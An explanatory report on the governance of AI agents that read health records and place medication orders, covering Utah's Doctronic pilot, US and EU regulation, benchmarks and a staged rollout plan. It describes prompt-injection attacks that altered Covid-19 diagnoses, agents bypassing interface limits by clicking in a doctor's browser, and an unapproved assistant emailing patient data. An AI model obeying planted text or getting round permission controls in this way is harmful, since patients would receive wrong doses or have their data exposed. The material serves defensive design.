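In US hospitals at the end of 2026, AI systems mostly read charts or draft text for a clinician to sign. In September, OpenAI gave ChatGPT for Healthcare read-only access to Epic, one of the most widely used electronic health record systems. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026), a clinician can ask about recent medication changes, laboratory results or unresolved problems, and the answer can point to supporting evidence in the chart. In OpenAI's evaluation, physicians rated an average of 99.1% of responses as safe. The lowest share, 97.9%, was for reviewing medication history and safety, a task that matters most before prescribing. Because the connection can't place orders, a wrong answer affects treatment only if a clinician acts on it.

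Drafting is also common. "Ambient" documentation software listens to a visit and drafts the note, which the clinician edits and signs. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) mentions an assistant that OpenAI built with Penda Health, a primary-care provider. It makes suggestions to clinicians during live care but takes no action itself.

*Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026) reports that Epic intends to let outside agents connect to its software through MCP. Epic has not announced which functions it will expose, and these will affect what agents can do more than the protocol will. If Epic's server offers no ordering tool, no agent can order drugs through it. An Epic executive said that patients and health systems, not Epic, decide which applications connect, so each hospital would have to review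 the tools itself.

### Utah's prescription renewals

The clearest exception to clinician sign-off is a pilot in Utah that may eventually let an AI system renew prescriptions without a person approving each one. Utah runs a regulatory "sandbox" in which officials waive certain rules so companies can test new technology. The telehealth company Doctronic joined in January 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a resident picks one of about 190 medicines, answers some questions and pays $4. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or transfers the patient to one of the company's doctors.

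Who signs a renewal depends on the phase. Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewal goes out, and the next 1,000 after the renewals go out. The system then works alone, involving a clinician only when its own rules require it. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, instead describes the later review as a random sample of about 10%.

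The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* lists the pilot as in its first phase. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that doctors were reviewing every renewal and that Doctronic expected to automate them fully soon.

From January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, according to data Doctronic gave the state. The company reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, although an outside team that attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities.

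The initial review is also small for the confidence it has to support. If doctors checked 250 renewals in one group of medicines and found no dangerous mistakes, they could be 95% confident only that the rate of such mistakes was below about 1.2%, or 12 in every thousand renewals.

Doctors objected to the pilot early on. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact, and 11 members called on the state to halt the program because of the risk of side effects and drug interactions. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that it looked forward to involving the board more in vetting future pilots.

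The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) makes a stronger case for the pilot. Ordinary renewals often go through a queue, where a covering clinician approves them with little review of recent laboratory results or vital signs. The AI should therefore be compared with a hurried clinician rather than an ideal one. But the memorandum acknowledges that national data on these reviews are limited, and a weak human check does not show that the AI catches more problems.

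Utah has continued to expand the programme with three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). Two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

On 24 November, the state also published a draft law for its 2027 legislative session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes three classes of clinical AI. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system can act first and leave the provider's review for later, as long as it keeps to a written protocol with prior approval. The third class, integrated autonomous systems, covers diagnosis, treatment and prescribing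 with no "meaningful review" at all. For a review to be meaningful, a provider has to assess the particular output for the particular patient before the patient receives it, and must be free to change or reject it. Five practices would not count:

- reviewing only some of the outputs
- reviewing an output that the patient has already received
- verifying that the software worked or the paperwork is in order, but not the output itself
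- treating a clinician's silence as approval
- overloading the clinician, or allowing too little time or information to judge each output

Under this definition, neither version of Doctronic's later checks would be meaningful review, and neither would a short delay during which a doctor could cancel an order. The definition's last item would make approval fatigue legally significant, since a hospital could not count a signature as review if the doctor had hundreds of orders to sign and no time to read them. Directive and autonomous systems could still operate, but only under a sandbox agreement.

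### Routes around the official interface

An agent that controls a doctor's browser can order drugs by clicking the order button, even if the hospital's MCP server offers only `get_patient` and `get_allergies`. At the event that Deans covered, Brendan Keeler of the consultancy HTD Health pointed out that software operating a screen can sometimes reach more of a workflow than an official interface allows.

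SMART scopes would not stop that click, because it comes through the doctor's own login session. The hospital can give screen-operating agents separate accounts with fewer permissions and put the allergy and dose checks inside the EHR, where they apply to clicks as well as tool calls. It should also consider offering a narrow, official ordering tool. Keeler noted that developers have a reason to use the screen when the official interface lacks a function, so a complete ban may push some of them to the screen, where there are fewer controls. Epic's Seth Howard added that direct connections can be faster and cheaper to run.

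Staff may also bring in agents that the hospital has never reviewed. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites a survey of 250 health security and AI officials in which 72% said AI tools or agents were entering use without formal IT approval. Only 28% said their organisation had agents in production, so many of the unapproved tools may be simpler software. The survey was conducted for Imprivata, a security company with a commercial interest in the problem.

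An unapproved agent can disclose patient information without access to the EHR. In 2024, an Otter meeting assistant joined a meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. The harmful write was the email, which a review of the EHR's tools would not have covered.

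### What US privacy law requires

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, has two sets of rules that are relevant to tool registration. The Security Rule protects electronic health information, and the Privacy Rule governs how organisations use and share health information.

The Security Rule requires hospitals to limit access to people and software programs that have been granted access rights, so a hospital can't treat an agent as outside the rule. Each user must also have a unique name or number for tracking, which a login shared by several people or agents would undermine. The rule's audit controls require hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold health information, so storing a log that nobody reads isn't enough. A third standard, which applies most directly to writes, requires hospitals to protect health information from improper alteration or destruction.

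Maiti notes that the Security Rule predates autonomous agents and that no published guidance covers their security in health care specifically, but argues that the rule's existing provisions are broad enough to apply. A hospital would have to decide for itself which access and audit controls are adequate for an agent, and document the decision.

The Privacy Rule's minimum-necessary standard requires reasonable efforts to limit health information to what is needed for a given purpose. The standard does not apply when a health care provider requests or receives information for treatment. This exemption does not cover a hospital's internal uses, so the hospital has to work out which roles need which kinds of information. This favours registering narrow tools. A billing agent's version of `get_patient` should return the address and insurance details, not psychiatric notes. A hospital that uses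 an outside company's model also generally needs a contract that requires the company to protect the data.

HIPAA does not cover whether an order is medically right. A hospital could comply with both rules and still let an authorised agent, whose actions are properly logged, order 5,000 mg of amoxicillin.

Some of these requirements may become stricter. In January 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed changes to the Security Rule that included a written inventory of an organisation's technology, which would make agents harder to overlook. Disclosure requirements for EHR vendors, however, are loosening. From 28 December 2026, vendors of certified EHRs will no longer have to disclose how their predictive tools work and perform. Utah's draft would instead require hospitals to obtain that information before deployment. Hospitals would also have to record each tool's version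 and class, the patients it covers, who may act on its output, who is told about failures and who handles legal claims. Most of these details would belong in a tool registry even without this requirement.

### When software that acts becomes a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, with several exclusions. The most relevant exclusion here, created by Congress in 2016, covers some decision-support software. Among other conditions, the software must support or make recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently rather than rely mainly on the software.

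An assistant that prepares an amoxicillin order and shows the doctor its reasons might qualify for this exclusion. One that sends the order to the pharmacy by itself would have trouble qualifying, because no professional reviews the recommendation before it takes effect. Software that loses the exclusion isn't automatically a device, but the hospital and the supplier would need another legal basis for treating it as unregulated.

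The FDA has not settled whether it regulates the AI in Utah's pilot. Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had sought FDA permission. Some experts believe the system falls under the FDA's authority. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) notes that the agency has signalled it does not plan to intervene. That helps Doctronic for now, but other suppliers can't safely treat the signal as an exemption.

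A doctor's sign-off can help keep software outside US device regulation, but in the EU it does not by itself exempt medical device software from assessment by an independent body. Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, medical device software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa, which requires this assessment. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death.

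Utah's draft also covers liability for a patient's injury, which is separate from device law. Anyone who controls a system that acts before review would count as a health care provider for malpractice claims. That includes the developer and anyone with the practical ability to configure or disable the system, which could include the hospital. If a clinician acts on a wrong output, the draft presumes the care was acceptable unless the system showed something that could reasonably have revealed the error, so the outcome of a case could depend on what appeared on the signing screen.

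Liability may also influence how doctors respond to an AI assistant's suggestions. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults judged a fictional radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Without AI in the story, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. That share fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A doctor who expects juries to react this way has a reason to accept a doubtful order from an assistant. The hospital can reduce that pressure by measuring and recording how often the assistant's suggestions are wrong.

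### What clinical benchmarks measure

Tests of agents on health records have improved quickly, but they measure different things. On MedAgentBench, the simulated record system, the best model completed 69.67% of tasks in early 2025. *PhysicianBench* (May 2026) is harder, with 100 long tasks based on real consultation cases and 670 points at which it checks the agent's work. The best of 12 agents completed 46% of the tasks and reliably solved only 28% over repeated attempts. Models released since then would probably do better. The benchmark does not yet cover medication management for hospital inpatients, so even a perfect score would leave much of what a ward's ordering tool does untested.

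The best evidence on ordering itself comes from Ferber and colleagues' tests of an agent called MIRA, published in June 2026. MIRA worked in a test copy of an EHR on 574 emergency cases, which were reconstructed from real records and covered eight diagnoses. It interviewed a simulated patient, ordered tests, prescribed drugs and scheduled procedures. On 311 cases that four board-certified physicians also handled, MIRA reached the right diagnosis 87.8% of the time and the physicians 78.1%.

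A physician then checked 468 of MIRA's prescriptions, including medicines that patients already took at home:

| Part of the prescription | Correct |
|---|---|
| Numeric dose | 457 (97.6%) |
| Dose unit | 460 (98.3%) |
| Frequency | 464 (99.1%) |
| Route, such as by mouth or by injection | 453 (97%) |

These are impressive results, but 11 prescriptions had the wrong number in the dose. At the same rate, an assistant that placed 1,000 orders a day would enter more than 20 wrong doses. Not all of them would be dangerous, and the EHR's checks or a pharmacist would catch some. In a separate safety review of 56 patients, the physician found no prescriptions that conflicted with a recorded allergy, but with a sample of that size, the true rate of such conflicts could still be about 5%.

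Newer models do not solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest rate of serious errors in the October 2026 radiology study, but it still made some. That study did not test drug orders.

A higher benchmark score can justify trying an agent on more work, but it isn't enough to decide which writes the agent may make. Benchmarks usually count all failures alike, but in a hospital an unfinished task wastes a doctor's time, whereas an order for the wrong drug may injure a patient. Most benchmarks also leave out attackers, lost replies and colleagues who change the chart at the same time. A score doesn't show who asked for an order, and it doesn't give anyone the legal authority to prescribe.

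A hospital could reasonably let a mediocre agent draft orders if doctors found the drafts useful and the system blocked all other actions. It could also refuse to let an agent that outperformed its doctors on diagnosis place orders autonomously, because the EHR could not reliably detect repeated orders. Ferber and colleagues recommend that physicians keep approving treatment recommendations. They expect early use to focus on narrow tasks such as reconciling home medications and suggesting orders that follow guidelines.

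### Two healthcare security studies

Maiti describes the difficulty of keeping nine agents secure at a healthcare technology company. The agents started on machines with no firewall, and staff tightened the configuration in stages. Another agent, with access to all nine machines, searched for exposed credentials, loose file permissions and differences between configurations. It found four high-severity problems, and staff or automated procedures fixed them all the same day. Six of the nine machines had no findings above low severity.

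The search agent created a new risk because anyone who took control of it could reach the whole fleet. The company logged the agent's actions where the agent could not alter them. Maiti suggests exploring two options that could help a hospital avoid some of this risk: scanning with ordinary software, or separating the program that finds problems from the one that fixes them.

The study is weaker evidence for the complete defence it recommends, which combines isolated containers, credential proxies, lists of permitted network destinations and labels on untrusted text. Maiti matches this defence to nine of eleven known attack patterns but does not measure how often the attacks succeed against it. The company was still moving to the system that includes several of these controls. The study claims a 90-day record, but its dated changes and audit span about five weeks. It shows that configuration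 problems arise in real healthcare companies and that regular audits can find them, but it does not show any agent writing safely in an EHR.

In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) ran attacks on an application that writes medical reports, some of which include a Covid-19 diagnosis. The original design gave one agent every tool and built its prompts from data that the user's browser could change. The redesign followed AI Trust, Risk and Security Management (TRiSM), a framework from the consultancy Gartner. The redesigned application divided the work among several agents, built the prompts on the server, screened incoming text and blocked each agent from using tools that were not on its list.

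Kearns tested both designs on five small commercial models, with malicious text in either the clinical fields or the reference X-ray records that the application looks up:

| | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks through X-ray records | 31% | 10% |
| Successful attacks through clinical fields | 42% | 25% |
| Successful attacks with aims outside the report, such as disclosing data | 21.7% | 2.5% |
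| Successful attempts to change the diagnosis through clinical fields | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Correct reports without an attack | 72.5% | 86.5% |

The redesign was good at stopping actions the agents did not need. In six attacks that had succeeded against the original design, the model still tried to call the tool the attacker wanted, but the redesign's list blocked it. But an agent that writes diagnoses needs permission to write them, so the controls barely affected attempts to change a diagnosis through the clinical fields. Of the 35 attacks that succeeded against the redesign, 32 changed the Covid-19 result or its probability. Two attacks that posed as physicians' notes worked on every model in both designs.

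A hospital's ordering tool has the same weakness. Limiting the assistant to `create_medication_order` stops it from emailing the chart to a stranger, but a planted note can still change the dose it orders. Kearns suggests, but has not tested, having the application insert values from trusted medical software after the model finishes writing, so that the model cannot alter them. For an order, the EHR could show the allergy list and the pharmacy's dose limit directly on the signing screen.

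The experiment has other limits. It used synthetic patients and ran each attack once per model and design, and one person scored the results. Kearns did not test larger models or attackers who adapt to the defences, and sorted the attacks by aim only after seeing the results. The experiment compared complete designs, so most of the improvement cannot be credited to a particular control.

### A worked decision on `create_medication_order`

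The example hospital does not have to choose between no orders and unrestricted orders. It can introduce the tool in four stages and stop at any of them:

| Guarantee | Read only | Draft | Pending until signed | Autonomous within limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded authority | Can read parts of the open chart | The same | Can create pending orders in the open chart, but not sign them | Can create only the kinds of order on an approved list |
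| Trustworthy instructions | No route for sending chart data out | Draft shows where each value came from | Drug and dose come from the doctor or a trusted source, or carry a warning | Untrusted text cannot trigger or change an order |
| Check on every call | Patient matches the open chart | Warnings about allergies and dose | EHR checks the order on saving and again on signing | The same checks, and refusal of anything outside the limits |
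| Human approval | Not needed for each lookup | Doctor enters the order | Doctor signs the exact order | Doctor approves a bounded set of orders in advance |
| Safe retry and undo | Lookups are safe to repeat | Nothing in the EHR to undo | Operation key and a tested way to withdraw the order | The same, with alerts to the pharmacy and nurse, and an off switch |
| Independent record | EHR logs each lookup | Host also logs the draft and its sources | EHR also logs the order and who signed it | Staff also compare orders with approvals every day |

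In the read-only stage, the hospital does not register `create_medication_order`. The assistant has its own identity and can look up medications and allergies in the chart the doctor has open. The hospital still needs to protect against planted instructions, which could make the assistant leak patient data through any tool that fetches web pages. The hospital also uses this stage to test whether failed lookups are clearly different from empty results.

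In the draft stage, the tool fills in an order form on the doctor's screen but saves nothing in the EHR. If the doctor asks for amoxicillin, 500 mg three times a day, the form shows those values and marks them as the doctor's own. If a dose came from the referral letter, the form cites the letter as the source. The doctor then places the order through the EHR, which runs its usual checks. A wrong draft can still mislead a busy doctor, so the hospital should count the errors that doctors correct and have a pharmacist check for errors they missed.

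The pending stage is the first in which the assistant writes to the chart. Before allowing this, the hospital has to show on a test copy of the EHR that a repeated request creates only one order, that a missing allergy list blocks the order, and that the assistant cannot sign orders through any available tool or screen. The pharmacy must not receive an unsigned order. The EHR should show the doctor the exact drug, dose, frequency and patient, and it should cancel the signature if any of them changes. Unsigned orders should expire, because a doctor could otherwise sign an old one after the patient's condition has changed.

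A long record of signed orders isn't enough to justify the autonomous stage, because doctors may have signed the orders without reading them. The hospital should have pharmacists independently review a random sample. It can also add deliberately wrong orders for dummy patients to the signing queue and measure how many the doctors catch. If they miss most of them, the signatures provide less protection than the hospital assumed, and it should fix that before removing any signature requirements.

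New amoxicillin orders should not move to the autonomous stage, because checking an order against coded limits doesn't establish whether the patient needs an antibiotic. A better candidate is a separate renewal tool that can only repeat an existing prescription at the same dose. For example, a doctor might allow it to renew one patient's blood pressure medicine three times in the next year if the latest kidney results are normal and nobody has recorded a relevant allergy. If any condition fails or any data is missing, the tool creates a pending order for the doctor instead.

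The doctor's advance approval limits what the tool can do but would probably not count as meaningful review under Utah's draft, because nobody examines each renewal before it reaches the patient. The hospital would therefore need legal advice about device regulation, malpractice and any state permission before it switched the tool on. It would also need to decide in advance when to switch the tool off, for instance after any renewal outside the limits, any order with no matching approval, or a model change that staff had not tested.

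On the evidence available in December 2026, the hospital could register `create_medication_order` for pending orders if its EHR passes those tests. If the EHR cannot recognise repeated requests or prevent the assistant from signing, the tool should stay at the draft stage.
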